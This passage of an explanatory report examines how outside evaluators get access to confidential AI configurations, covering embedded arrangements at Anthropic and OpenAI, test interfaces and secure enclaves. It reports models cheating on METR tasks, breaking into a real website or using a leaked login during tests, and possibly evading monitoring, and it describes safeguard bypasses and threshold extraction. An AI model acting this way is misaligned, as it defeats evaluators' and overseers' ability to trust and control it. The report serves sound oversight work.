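When Transluce disagrees with OpenAI about access or redactions, it first goes to its contact at OpenAI. It can then appeal to executives and to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can also go directly to the committee. This is better than appealing to the manager who made the decision, but the committee is still part of the organization under assessment, and an ordinary insurer may have nothing like it. The insurer and its evaluator could agree on an outside arbitrator, with a deadline of perhaps two weeks, because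 a report on an assistant that changes every month soon becomes outdated.

Contracts should not make payment depend on what evaluators find. OpenAI offers all its outside assessors payment, API credits or both, regardless of their findings. This removes the most direct financial pressure, but the company can still give the next contract to a more agreeable evaluator. Evaluators can refuse payment, as Transluce has for its pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. METR is funded by donations but accepts model access and free use from companies. An evaluator that takes no money may still depend on the company for access.

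### Products that need two agreements

An evaluator of the claims assistant may need separate agreements with the insurer and the developer. The insurer can show its own prompt, tools, and routing settings, but only the developer can agree to disclose its hidden tool instructions and classifier rules.

The evaluator also needs the developer's permission for some tests. Developers commonly forbid customers from attacking their safeguards, and an evaluator who sends 500 jailbreak attempts through the insurer's account could get it suspended, leaving the insurer's own customers without an assistant. A short letter from the developer allowing the tests from named accounts on named dates would prevent this without revealing any secrets.

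Two agreements can also conflict, for example if the insurer allows publication after 30 days but the developer requires written approval. If the evaluator finds that a dangerous request got past the developer's classifier and then the insurer's, the developer can delay a report that the insurer has agreed to. The evaluator should settle the publication terms with both before it sees anything. If the developer won't sign, the evaluator can still test the finished assistant and read the insurer's files, but its report should state that it couldn't examine the developer's part.

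Almost all publicly known agreements come from leading developers, which own both the model and much of the configuration. A small deployer has less bargaining power with its developer and might get no special terms.

### Reading the secret without taking it away

Working on the company's premises aims to prevent evaluators from copying the confidential configuration, whereas an NDA provides for penalties if someone leaks a copy. The evaluator's staff come to the company's offices and work on its computers, which can block file transfers and record which files the staff open. They take away only notes and results that the company has checked.

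This makes some older ways of sharing documents look risky. For a review in 2025, METR got a good deal of evidence from unredacted internal material from Anthropic, written answers to questions, and interviews with key employees. But the confidentiality of each document a company sends out depends on the recipient's security, and METR's two incidents in 2026 showed that even a careful evaluator can make mistakes.

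On-site work protects long secrets much better than short ones. An evaluator who reads 50,000 lines of tool code in the insurer's office can't memorize them, and will leave with a general understanding and a few details. But the same evaluator can easily remember that payments below €200 need no approval. The list of fraud signs falls between these two cases, since a reader who wanted to could probably memorize 20 of them. For short secrets, the insurer still depends on the NDA and the evaluator's honesty.

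The invented figures from the leak calculation can show when on-site work is worth its cost. Giving one evaluator a copy of the tool code added an expected loss of €19,000, assuming a 2% chance of a leak through the evaluator. If on-site work cut that chance to 0.5%, the added loss would be 0.005 × 0.95 × €1 million, or €4,750. The €14,250 saved could pay for a locked-down laptop and an employee to supervise for three weeks. For the system prompt, the same change would save only €1,200. The insurer should send the prompt by ordinary secure means and bring the evaluator in to read the code.

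If the evaluator works on the insurer's computers, the insurer can see which files the evaluator opened and which questions it tried, then adjust the assistant to pass the evaluation. The contract should restrict these records to the security team and bar the people who build the assistant from seeing them. Evaluators may also have to work without their usual tools, although Transluce negotiated the right to use some of its own at OpenAI.

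### Source code inspection in court

Courts have long used locked rooms for inspecting source code. The federal court for the Northern District of California, which covers Silicon Valley, publishes a model protective order for patent and trade secret lawsuits. A protective order is a judge's instruction about who may see confidential evidence and how. Under the model order, the company shows its code in a secured room, on a secured computer with no internet access. The other side may search the code but not copy it to any device, and it may ask for printouts of limited portions it needs for the case.

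The model order also covers whether a company's staff may watch outsiders at work, a question AI companies have recently raised. The owner of the code may visually monitor the reviewers, but only to make sure that nobody records, copies or transmits the code. An optional cooling-off rule bars people who have seen certain secrets from helping to write patents in the same field for two years after the case ends. This restricts only the work in which they would be most tempted to use the secrets.

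*State v. Pickett*, the New Jersey case about the DNA program TrueAllele, shows how such conditions can become an obstacle. Corey Pickett was charged with murder, and the prosecution wanted to use TrueAllele's analysis against him. His lawyers asked to examine the source code. Cybergenetics, which makes the program, offered to let their experts see it under a strict NDA that would have made them liable for $1 million if the code got out. The defence objected that the conditions would hinder the review and scare experts away.

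Mark Perlin, a co-founder of Cybergenetics, also argued that reading the code would be impractical. The program had about 170,000 lines, and one person reading ten lines an hour would need about 17,000 hours, or eight and a half working years, to get through them. But a reviewer doesn't have to read every line at the same speed. A good one would run the program on difficult cases and then read the parts responsible for odd results.

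The trial judge sided with the prosecution. In 2021 the appeals court reversed this decision and ordered disclosure of the code and related documents under a protective order, so Cybergenetics had to share its secret but got protection for it. The insurer could use the same locked-room arrangement, but should probably leave out the fixed million-dollar penalty because it might lead a university group to turn down the work, even though a large bank could afford it.

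In court, a company that sets unreasonable conditions on access has to defend them to a judge who can overrule it. Private evaluations have no judge, so an evaluator invited by the company can only complain, or leave and explain why if its contract allows. Nobody has a right to audit an insurer's chatbot comparable to a criminal defendant's right to a fair trial.

### The embedded arrangements of 2026

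Leading AI developers moved towards on-site evaluation in the autumn of 2026, after the Hugging Face attack. Embedded evaluators work on the company's premises and use its equipment. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that tests of a finished model could not have caught that incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. It also argued that many risks depend as much on the procedures and controls around a model as on the model itself. Apollo sells evaluations and would benefit from more of this work, but the second argument fits the results of experiments with scaffolds and filters.

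In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised embedded evaluators "employee-like access", and OpenAI's Sam Altman soon made a similar promise. On October 15, Anthropic announced that it had started giving METR this access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff received company equipment and workspace. According to Anthropic, they can use its internal tools nearly as freely as its own risk assessment team can. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the company can't veto their conclusions. Anthropic has also engaged SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators.

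OpenAI took a narrower approach. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, it introduced pilots with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. Each pilot has an agreed scope. Most of the work concerns alignment (whether a model pursues the goals its developer intended) and the systems that monitor models.

| Arrangement | Scope | Access | Publication |
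|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | Risk assessments by six METR staff | Internal tools and systems, much like Anthropic's own risk team; company hardware and workspace | No veto; Anthropic may require redactions on limited grounds |
| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Six staff for four months; whether models try to undermine human control | Selected models, training data and monitoring records; pre-approved employees | Two reports; redactions of confidential information; OpenAI must attest to what employees said, or Apollo must confirm it independently |
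| OpenAI and METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by reward); a test of monitoring may follow | Versions of the model from that run, plus training and monitoring records | Independent, subject to redactions and requests for delay |
| OpenAI and Transluce | Six weeks; the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models, including their raw reasoning; selected tests, transcripts and safety documents; OpenAI's devices | Transluce has editorial control, but OpenAI may request redactions; no results on internal-only models |
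| OpenAI and Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training | Model internals, which Goodfire analyses with its own platform | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers; some findings public |

Under the attestation term, Apollo can publish something important it learns from an OpenAI employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it some other way. This protects OpenAI from news coverage based on a junior employee's guess, but it also lets OpenAI decide which of its employees' remarks count as evidence. Refusing to confirm something has a downside for OpenAI, because Apollo may publicly disclose the refusal and explain how it limits Apollo's conclusions.

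Transluce has published the fullest set of terms. Its staff were to start in early December 2026 and can ask for more access, which OpenAI can grant or refuse. Transluce will report what it requested, what OpenAI refused, and how this affected its conclusions. It will test at least one internal-only model, whose results it can't publish. The Safety and Security Committee will receive the complete findings, so someone outside management will see them.

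That restriction would be a serious problem in the insurer's case. If the insurer treated each unreleased configuration as "internal-only", an evaluator who found a fault before launch would have no right to tell customers. A better rule would end the restriction when the configuration, or the faulty part of it, goes into use.

The arrangement with Goodfire is closer to consulting than auditing. Mowshowitz compares it to contract work, and the main readers of Goodfire's work are OpenAI's researchers. Consulting can make a model safer without giving the public an independent opinion about it.

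Anthropic's redaction right may also be wider than it first appeared. The company's October announcement allowed only narrow redactions, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published three weeks later, states that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from it. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could disclose these removals, which OpenAI's 2025 wording might not have allowed.

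### The negotiations over publication

Two days before Anthropic's announcement, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Amodei had said in September that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised "editorial independence". The report relies on two unnamed people familiar with the talks and describes negotiations that were changing quickly. Anthropic's final terms did not include a veto.

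The companies feared that embedded staff could take secrets to rivals. One source told Reuters that the measures under discussion included having company employees observe the evaluators and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. The restriction on working at two companies seems fair, since it is hard to keep two rivals' secrets apart while advising both. It would make staffing harder for an evaluator with few experts, although less so than a long cooling-off period.

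Observers are harder to justify. They might catch someone photographing a screen, but a camera could do the same, and a ban on phones could prevent it. An employee who wants to mention a problem will hesitate with a colleague from the legal department in the room, especially after the dismissals at OpenAI. If a company insists on observers, it could adopt the California court's rule, let them watch only for copying, and keep them out of interviews.

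A third person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that the information companies value most can overlap with what evaluators need to judge risk, which leads to arguments over redactions. The overlap should be smaller for the insurer, since an evaluator can report on unapproved payments without mentioning the insurer's coverage rules or fraud signs.

### Criticism of the arrangements

Several researchers think OpenAI's pilots fall well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the pilots were very narrow in scope and only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees. None could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo's staff have to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee who approaches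 them without prior approval. Von Arx considers interviews important because employees can tell evaluators what they're missing.

OpenAI replied to NPR that embedded evaluations have no standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to more employees and ask OpenAI to confirm what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the access was deep and covered some of the company's most sensitive tools and models.

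The evaluators largely accept the critics' description of their access. Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's, and Apollo calls its project a pilot "towards" embedded evaluations. The two sides disagree about whether limited access is worth accepting. Transluce expects to return in early 2027 with broader access, though it has not finalized the details. Starting small will have been sensible if that happens, but the critics will have been right if OpenAI keeps the same limits year after year while advertising its outside assessors.

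Gyges (2026) raises a different objection to Anthropic's arrangement in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR isn't independent enough, has too few people, and has no authority that Anthropic can't take away. He wrote in September, before the terms were public, but his point about authority still applies. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, but a bank can't dismiss its supervisor, and Anthropic gave METR access voluntarily and can end it. The same would be true of almost any evaluator the insurer invited in.

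Gyges bases his argument about independence partly on METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it shares a building with some of them. He thinks the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR. METR has a conflict-of-interest policy and promises to disclose any conflicts it can't remove, which is more than many consultants offer. But disclosing a friendship doesn't make the evaluator any tougher. In a field this small, strict rules might exclude most people who can do the work.

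Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* on the law and policy site Just Security, likewise questions whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight. Cotra (2026) argues more broadly in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that because the science of AI risk is so immature, the field can't develop safety standards if it has to rely on evaluators' opaque judgment. Better NDAs would help with this only if they let evaluators publish more of their evidence.

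Anthropic replies that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. White (2026), its head for the UK and Ireland, told a parliamentary committee in December that redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify, and called this a trade-off that the company continues to assess. Cotra's objection is weaker for a claims assistant, because many questions about it have definite answers, such as whether it can pay out money, and a second evaluator could repeat the test. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of Hugging Face, has similarly said that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes.

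### The AEF-1 standard

Evaluators have tried to avoid negotiating every clause from scratch. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of organizations that test AI systems, publishes AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations. These conditions cover the evaluator's independence, its access to what it needs, and its freedom to tell readers how it did the evaluation. An evaluator can show a reluctant company the standard and explain that other evaluators expect the same conditions.

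Transluce plans to use AEF-1 in its final report to document the conditions it worked under at OpenAI. If other evaluators do the same, readers will be able to compare the terms of a six-week pilot with those of a four-month one without searching two announcements. They will also see more easily when a company has refused something its rivals allow.

AEF-1 is voluntary, and a company that dislikes it can look for an evaluator who doesn't insist on it. Evaluators also wrote it, so it reflects their view of what they need. The developers' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum (2025), describes outside assessments in its own account of good practice as something its members use "where appropriate", which leaves the decision with the developer. OpenAI also has a point about the lack of standards for embedded work, because AEF-1 sets minimum requirements for outside evaluations in general and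 doesn't cover whether an evaluator working on the company's premises should be able to read Slack.

The insurer could do the same with a one-page statement at the front of the evaluator's report. It would state who paid, who approved the staff, which parts of the configuration the evaluator requested and received, whether the evaluator read them on-site, and whether redactions changed any conclusion. The statement would reveal nothing about the prompt or the code, and a customer or regulator could read it in two minutes.

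## Test interfaces that run a configuration without showing it

An evaluator can answer many questions about a configuration by running it, without reading it. Under structured access, a company lets outsiders use a system through an interface that permits only chosen operations. The insurer would set up a test copy of its claims assistant on its own servers, with the same system prompt, tools, scaffold and classifiers as the real product. The evaluator would log in and submit invented claims. The interface would return the assistant's answer to each claim, plus any extra signals the two sides had agreed on, such as a note that a classifier had blocked a draft. The prompt and the code would stay on the insurer's servers.

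### Where the idea comes from

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022), a paper on how to release AI models safely, points out that a model is both information, which people can copy and alter, and a tool, which people can use. A company can let people use the tool without sharing the information, and can withdraw access later.

In one of his examples, Microsoft researchers worried that their chatbot DialoGPT would produce offensive text, so they released it without the last piece of code it needed to produce text. People either couldn't use it at all or found substitute code and could use it however they liked. An evaluator would have a similar problem if lawyers cut the fraud signs from the evaluator's copy of the insurer's prompt, because an assistant running on the shortened prompt would behave differently from the real one. An interface can run the whole prompt, including the parts the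 evaluator may not read.

For closer inspection, Shevlane suggested that an outside researcher could write an automated test, and the developer could run it on its private model and send back the results. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, call the ability to run any process on a system without copying it "de facto white-box" access. The same method works on a prompt. The insurer's evaluator could submit a program that searches the text for references to nationality or postcode and returns only the number of matches.

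GovAI's *Sharing Powerful AI Models* proposed special logins that would give researchers deeper access than paying customers get. For *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) then studied published papers and interviewed AI researchers to find out what access they needed. Querying a model repeatedly was enough for many evaluations, but researchers who knew little about a model's design or training often couldn't explain its behavior. Bucknall and Trager recommended "research APIs" that would tell researchers which model they were using, keep old versions available, and reserve the most sensitive functions for the most trusted researchers.

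A research API could share infrastructure with the commercial API or run as a separate service. A separate service can have tighter security, but for someone evaluating a finished product, it adds another place where the test copy may differ from what customers use.

Small deployers may not be able to afford their own interface. Shevlane suggested a central organization that would host many developers' models, and an insurers' association could similarly host its members' claims assistants. A shared host would attract hackers, as evaluators do, because it would hold many companies' confidential configurations.

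### What the interface can switch, record and hide

| Control | Question it answers | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Switch off the system prompt, or a section of it | Do the company's instructions cause this behaviour? | The effect of the hidden text, and so a hint of its content |
| Switch off a classifier | Does the model or the filter prevent this? | What the product would do unfiltered |
| Replace a tool with a harmless stand-in | What would the assistant do if it could act? | The tool's purpose, inputs and form of reply |
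| Fix the version | Did the product change between two tests? | When the company releases changes |
| Flag each filter intervention | Did the model fail, or did a filter block it? | Examples of what the filter catches |
| Return tool-call logs with secret fields masked | What did the assistant do, and in what order? | Part of the company's workflow |
| Raise rate limits | Is a rare failure or a small difference real? | Nothing directly, but extraction gets easier |

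An evaluator would learn more by switching off one section of the insurer's prompt, such as the fraud signs, than by switching off the whole prompt, which would turn the claims assistant into a general chatbot. To allow this, the insurer has to divide the prompt into labelled sections, and the labels reveal its outline. Removing 20 lines also shortens the prompt, which might itself affect the answers, so a careful evaluator would ask the insurer to substitute harmless text of similar length.

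A flag reveals much less than a classifier's score, which rates how likely a request or answer is to be prohibited. Charnock and colleagues count switching classifiers on and off as black-box access, but they count seeing the classifiers' responses as a deeper level of access. An attacker who sees scores can reword a blocked request, check whether the score has fallen, and repeat until the request passes. Evaluators testing safeguards may need scores to do the same, but flags are enough for those checking for equal treatment.

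Masking too much of a log can prevent the evaluator from finding rules in the configuration. In a log entry, the insurer might replace the customer's name with a code but show that the assistant opened a claim file with an estimate of €180. If each customer keeps the same code, the evaluator can follow one person's claims without learning who they are. But if the insurer also hid the estimates, the evaluator couldn't discover that amounts below €200 trigger automatic payments.

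To keep the version from changing, the insurer has to freeze both its own files and the model it rents. It can freeze the model only if the developer keeps that model available.

Higher limits matter for testing agents as well as for statistics. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites tests in which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) raised the budget for simulated cyberattacks from 10 million to 100 million tokens, the word fragments that models process. Performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the highest budget. However, Shevlane lists query limits as one defence against people who train a copy of a model on its outputs, so a company should lift them only for the evaluator's account and only during the test.

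### METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows what an evaluator can learn with fairly generous remote access. OpenAI gave METR the final version of the model and a "railfree" version without the usual safeguards. It also let METR read the model's raw reasoning, supplied a guide to setting up its Codex scaffold, and updated its answers to METR's questionnaire about risk. The guide is consistent with OpenAI's playbook, in which the company asks people testing its models' abilities to run at least a baseline through Codex.

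METR tried to measure the model's time horizon, the length of task (in hours of human work) at which it succeeds half the time. The model kept cheating. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than it had for any other public model on ReAct, one of its standard scaffolds.

The estimate therefore depended almost entirely on how METR counted the cheating. Counting it as failure gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting it as success gave more than 270 hours, which is beyond what METR's tasks can reliably measure. Discarding those attempts gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR didn't consider any of these figures robust. It also thinks the scaffold's prompts and task wording can affect how much a model cheats, so the cheating rate on ReAct may not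 match the rate customers see in Codex.

METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol's software and research abilities were not far beyond those of other leading models. It did not believe that the model could fully automate AI research or had reached OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for self-improvement. METR based these conclusions partly on the long-term trend in AI progress and partly on benchmark scores it had to get from OpenAI.

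METR couldn't use the interface to answer one of its most important questions. OpenAI had caught and reported the model's fairly obvious misbehaviour, which METR found somewhat reassuring. But if a later model appeared to misbehave less, it might be better behaved, or it might have learned to evade OpenAI's monitoring. METR considers it impossible to tell which in a traditional evaluation before release, because that requires deep access to the company's internal systems.

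OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post. METR had an informal understanding that the staff would check only for confidential information, and it says it didn't change its conclusions or tone because of their review. METR could publish anything that depended only on public information, but OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. It had accepted the same approval condition when it evaluated an earlier model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

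An interface that returns only agreed signals gives the company less reason to require approval of the evaluator's report, because the company has already decided what the evaluator may see. An insurer, for example, could reasonably check the report for passages from its prompt that had slipped into the assistant's answers, but it would have little reason to demand approval of the rest.

### Access for US and UK government testers

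Government testers have had more configurations to work with. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the company gave AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), versions of its models ranging from unprotected to fully protected. Testers could develop an attack on an unprotected model and then adapt it to increasingly strong defences. They also saw live classifier scores and documents about the safeguards. They found, for example, that an attacker could get past an early classifier by falsely claiming that a human had reviewed the content.

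OpenAI made a similar arrangement with AISI in May 2025. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), AISI got prototypes of the safeguards, models with some protections removed, and the reasoning of the models that monitor for misuse. OpenAI switched off individual protections so that AISI could test the others, and it built special configurations to follow up on what AISI found. AISI produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Tests of the bare model would have missed some of the faults, because they were in product configurations that let harmful material enter or leave without triggering moderation.

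CAISI tested a finished product, ChatGPT Agent, and found two security flaws that at first looked useless to attackers. When CAISI combined them with a technique for hijacking the agent, the attack worked about half the time. It could have let an attacker control the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

Both companies published these accounts themselves and naturally focus on problems they had fixed, though UK AISI welcomed the posts and directed readers to them. OpenAI acknowledges that real attackers wouldn't have had the same tools or information, and that it had disabled the system that bans suspicious accounts. An attack AISI found under these conditions proves that a weakness existed, but is less useful for judging how easily a criminal would have found it.

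Government testers of leading models now commonly get this kind of access. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced in May 2026 that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations and that developers often supplied models with reduced or no safeguards. An insurer's evaluator lacks a government tester's standing and would have to negotiate each switch.

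### Switching the insurer's classifier on and off

Suppose the evaluator wants to know whether the claims assistant treats two groups of customers alike. The evaluator writes 400 pairs of claims that differ only in the customer's name, which suggests group A in one claim and group B in the other. The interface runs all 800 claims twice, first with the insurer's output classifier on and then with it off, and reports whether each claim went to a human adjuster. The developer's classifiers stay on in both runs because the insurer can't switch them off. The results below are invented.

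| Output classifier | Group A sent to an adjuster | Group B sent to an adjuster | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | 72 of 400 (18%) | 112 of 400 (28%) | 10 points |
| Off | 60 of 400 (15%) | 64 of 400 (16%) | 1 point |

With the classifier on, the two claims had different outcomes in 76 pairs. Group B's claim went to an adjuster in 58 of these, and group A's in 18. If names made no difference, a split this uneven would occur less than once in 100,000 tests. With the classifier off, 40 pairs had different outcomes, and they split 22 to 18, which could easily be chance.

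The evaluator should test the 9-point change in the gap, because finding one gap statistically significant and the other not doesn't show that the classifier is responsible. If the two runs are independent, the 95% confidence interval for this change is about 4 to 14 points, so the classifier very probably causes most of the difference. The rest of the assistant could still contribute, because the 1-point gap has an interval from about −2 to 4 points.

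The retry loop hands a claim to an adjuster only after the classifier rejects three drafts, so the evaluator sees the handovers but not the individual rejections. Among claims that avoided an adjuster with the classifier off, switching it on sent 3.5% of group A's and 14.3% of group B's to one. If the classifier rejects each draft independently, it must be rejecting about 33% of drafts for group A and 52% for group B, and the loop turns this moderate difference into a fourfold difference in handovers. A flag on every rejected draft would let the evaluator measure the rejection rates directly.

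Each flag could also include the reason for the rejection. If most of the extra rejections fell under the rule against revealing another customer's data, the classifier might be misclassifying surnames that are common in group B as the names of other customers. The insurer could correct this and run the same 400 pairs again. The evaluator could then report the fault and the repair without seeing the classifier's rules.

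Anthropic has done something similar with the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which is responsible for the country's nuclear weapons. Anthropic wrote hundreds of artificial prompts, some concerning and some harmless, ran them through a classifier and sent the scores to the NNSA, which checked them against the expected labels. This way, the NNSA didn't have to share classified information and Anthropic didn't have to share users' conversations. But Anthropic both wrote the prompts and ran the test. The insurer's evaluator should choose its own claims, because the company could leave out the ones its product handles badly.

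### What the answers can give away

The main weakness of a test interface is that its free-text answers can reveal the configuration. An evaluator can use the same extraction techniques as a rival, with higher rate limits and perhaps fewer filters.

The insurer can limit this by restricting what the interface returns. The paired test needs only a yes or no for each run, and 1,600 such answers carry at most 1,600 bits, or 200 bytes. That is far too little to reproduce an 8,000-character prompt but enough to reveal a short secret. For example, an evaluator could find a payment threshold between €1 and €10,000 to the nearest euro with 14 claims, by halving the range each time.

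Some tests require the full text of the assistant's answers, because an evaluator can't judge from yes-or-no results whether the assistant gives unlawful advice. For those tests, the insurer could filter the answers, but it would still depend on the NDA.

### Test copies that differ from the product

The company could serve evaluators a special copy that behaves better than the configuration it deploys. Limiting tests to a fixed version doesn't prevent this, because the company supplies the version label, so evaluators need separate ways to check that the label is accurate.

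A test copy can also mislead people by accident. If the stand-in for the insurer's "open a claim file" tool only returned a claim number, the evaluator would never see the older claims system's automatic payments and might wrongly clear the assistant. The stand-in has to imitate the older system too. Invented customer records can cause the same kind of error. The test copy shouldn't contain real records, because with the classifier off, the assistant might reveal other customers' data. But if none of the invented customers shared a surname, the suspected fault with group B's names would not show up in the test.

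OpenAI has built a much more elaborate stand-in. To replay its staff's past coding sessions with a new model without touching real systems, it had a second model imitate the tools. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), this simulator had a copy of the code from the time of the original session and a database of earlier tool calls and replies. OpenAI then showed GPT-5.6 Sol a real session alongside a simulated one and asked it to pick the real one. It chose wrongly 42% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. But a realistic simulation can still lack an important fault that the real system has.

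Stand-ins can also be connected to the real world by accident. In August 2026, OpenAI (2026) reported an accident at Irregular, a company that tests the hacking skills of OpenAI's models. Irregular had told the models to attack a fictional target and said they had no internet access. But a configuration mistake gave them access, the target's made-up name matched a real domain, and one model broke into the website there.

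AISI had a related problem that July, in an evaluation where it had deliberately allowed internet access and disabled the cyber classifiers. To help it attack a simulated network, GPT-5.6 Sol used a login token that another company's agent had left in public and registered accounts with outside services. AISI contained the activity within about an hour of detecting it, three days after the evaluation began. The insurer's risks are more ordinary. For example, if its test copy were still connected to the older claims system, invented claims could trigger real payments.

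### Models that notice they are being tested

A model that recognizes a test may behave differently. OpenAI had another model read GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning for signs that it was thinking about how someone would grade or monitor it. These signs appeared more often in a set of alignment tests than they did for GPT-5.5, particularly in tests with impossible coding tasks. They were very rare when OpenAI replayed real conversations.

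When a model notices that it is being tested, the result doesn't always change. OpenAI's playbook describes an Apollo Research test that gave GPT-5.5 a reason to underperform by suggesting that high scores might block its release. In 52% of the samples, Apollo found clear signs that the model suspected an alignment test, compared with none in versions of the test without that incentive. GPT-5.5 still answered correctly.

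The claims assistant handles each claim in a separate conversation, so it can't detect that 400 pairs are nearly identical. A claim from "John Test" of "1 Example Street" might still reveal the test. The evaluator could avoid this by adapting real past claims and changing the customers' details. The model's raw reasoning would help the evaluator check whether the model had detected the test anyway, but only the developer can supply that reasoning, and it may repeat parts of the insurer's prompt.

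## Secure enclaves for testing with secrets on both sides

A test interface hides the insurer's configuration from the evaluator, but not the evaluator's tests from the insurer, which could save them to prepare for the next evaluation. Developers can also train a model on the tests. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) warns that a developer could do this to make its model underperform on a test, or behave safely only during that test. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that current methods protect evaluators' secrets particularly badly.

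A secure enclave, also called a trusted execution environment, could protect both sides' secrets. It is a part of a processor designed to keep the machine's owner from reading its memory. The insurer would load its configuration, the evaluator would load its tests, and only the results would come out.

### How an enclave test runs

Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe the procedure in detail. For the claims assistant, it would go roughly like this:

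1. The insurer and the evaluator agree on the program that will run, the results it may release and who will receive them.
2. One of them rents a machine with an enclave and starts the software. That party can switch the machine off but has no other special power over it.
3. As the machine starts, each layer of software computes a hash of the next layer before handing over control. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one character of the code.
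4. The chip signs the hashes with a private key, which it derives from secret numbers that the manufacturer burned into it. This signed statement is called a remote attestation.
5. Each party checks the attestation for itself. It uses the manufacturer's published certificates to confirm that the signature came from a genuine chip, and it compares the hashes with those of the agreed software. It also looks for a random number that it has just sent, so that nobody can pass off an old attestation as a new one.
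6. Each party encrypts its secret with a public key that the enclave created at startup and included in the attestation. Only that enclave can decrypt the secret.
7. Both parties approve the run. The enclave tests the assistant, releases the agreed results and shuts down, which destroys the key to everything in its memory.

A matching hash shows which software started, but that software may be unsafe. If it allows remote logins, for example, an administrator could change it after everyone has checked the attestation. The enclave therefore needs a stripped-down operating system with no remote login, keyboard or screen. Outsiders should also be able to rebuild the software from public source code and get the same hashes, so that even one honest person who gets different hashes can expose a substitution.

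The insurer can't publish its scaffold, though, and the evaluator may want to hide its grading code. Trask and colleagues let each party black out parts of its code as long as those parts use only operations from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave. This is possible because even a secret program consists of ordinary operations, such as adding numbers, that aren't secret. A program called syft-restrict checks that the hidden parts use only approved operations, so the evaluator can be fairly confident that code it can't read won't leak its tests.

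The check doesn't show that customers are served by the hidden code. An insurer could load a more lenient list of fraud signs for the test and still pass every step above, so evaluators need separate evidence that the attested version is the one handling live traffic.

### Whom each side still has to trust

The owner of the machine can't read the enclave's memory without help from the chip's manufacturer, at least in theory. Both parties therefore have to trust the owner and the manufacturer not to collude against them. They also have to trust the manufacturer's lowest-level software, which is closed. Trask and colleagues note that this software is the same for every customer, so a cloud company can't tailor it to a particular victim.

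Someone also has to read all the open software, which can be expensive. NCC Group (2025), a security consultancy, spent 100 person-days reviewing Private AI Compute, a Google service that processes requests from phone apps on protected servers. The review excluded the underlying AMD-based enclave platform. At an assumed €1,000 a day, a similar review would cost €100,000, while under the invented figures for the insurer, giving an evaluator its tool code adds only €19,000 in expected loss. Enclave software for a single test could be much simpler than Google's service, but a small deployer would still do better to use software that others have already reviewed.

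### The Gemini pilot

In August 2026, Google DeepMind and its partners announced the first test of this kind on a leading developer's private model. OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, had tried the method in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute. That trial involved no real secrets, since the model was GPT-2, which anyone can download, and the test was five rows from a public biology dataset. Loading the files and running the test took 1 minute 11 seconds, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

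The new pilot used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller and cheaper models. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, evaluated it with prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by MLCommons. No model had processed these prompts before, and they covered subjects such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate evaluation with its own prompts about harmful content in Singapore's context.

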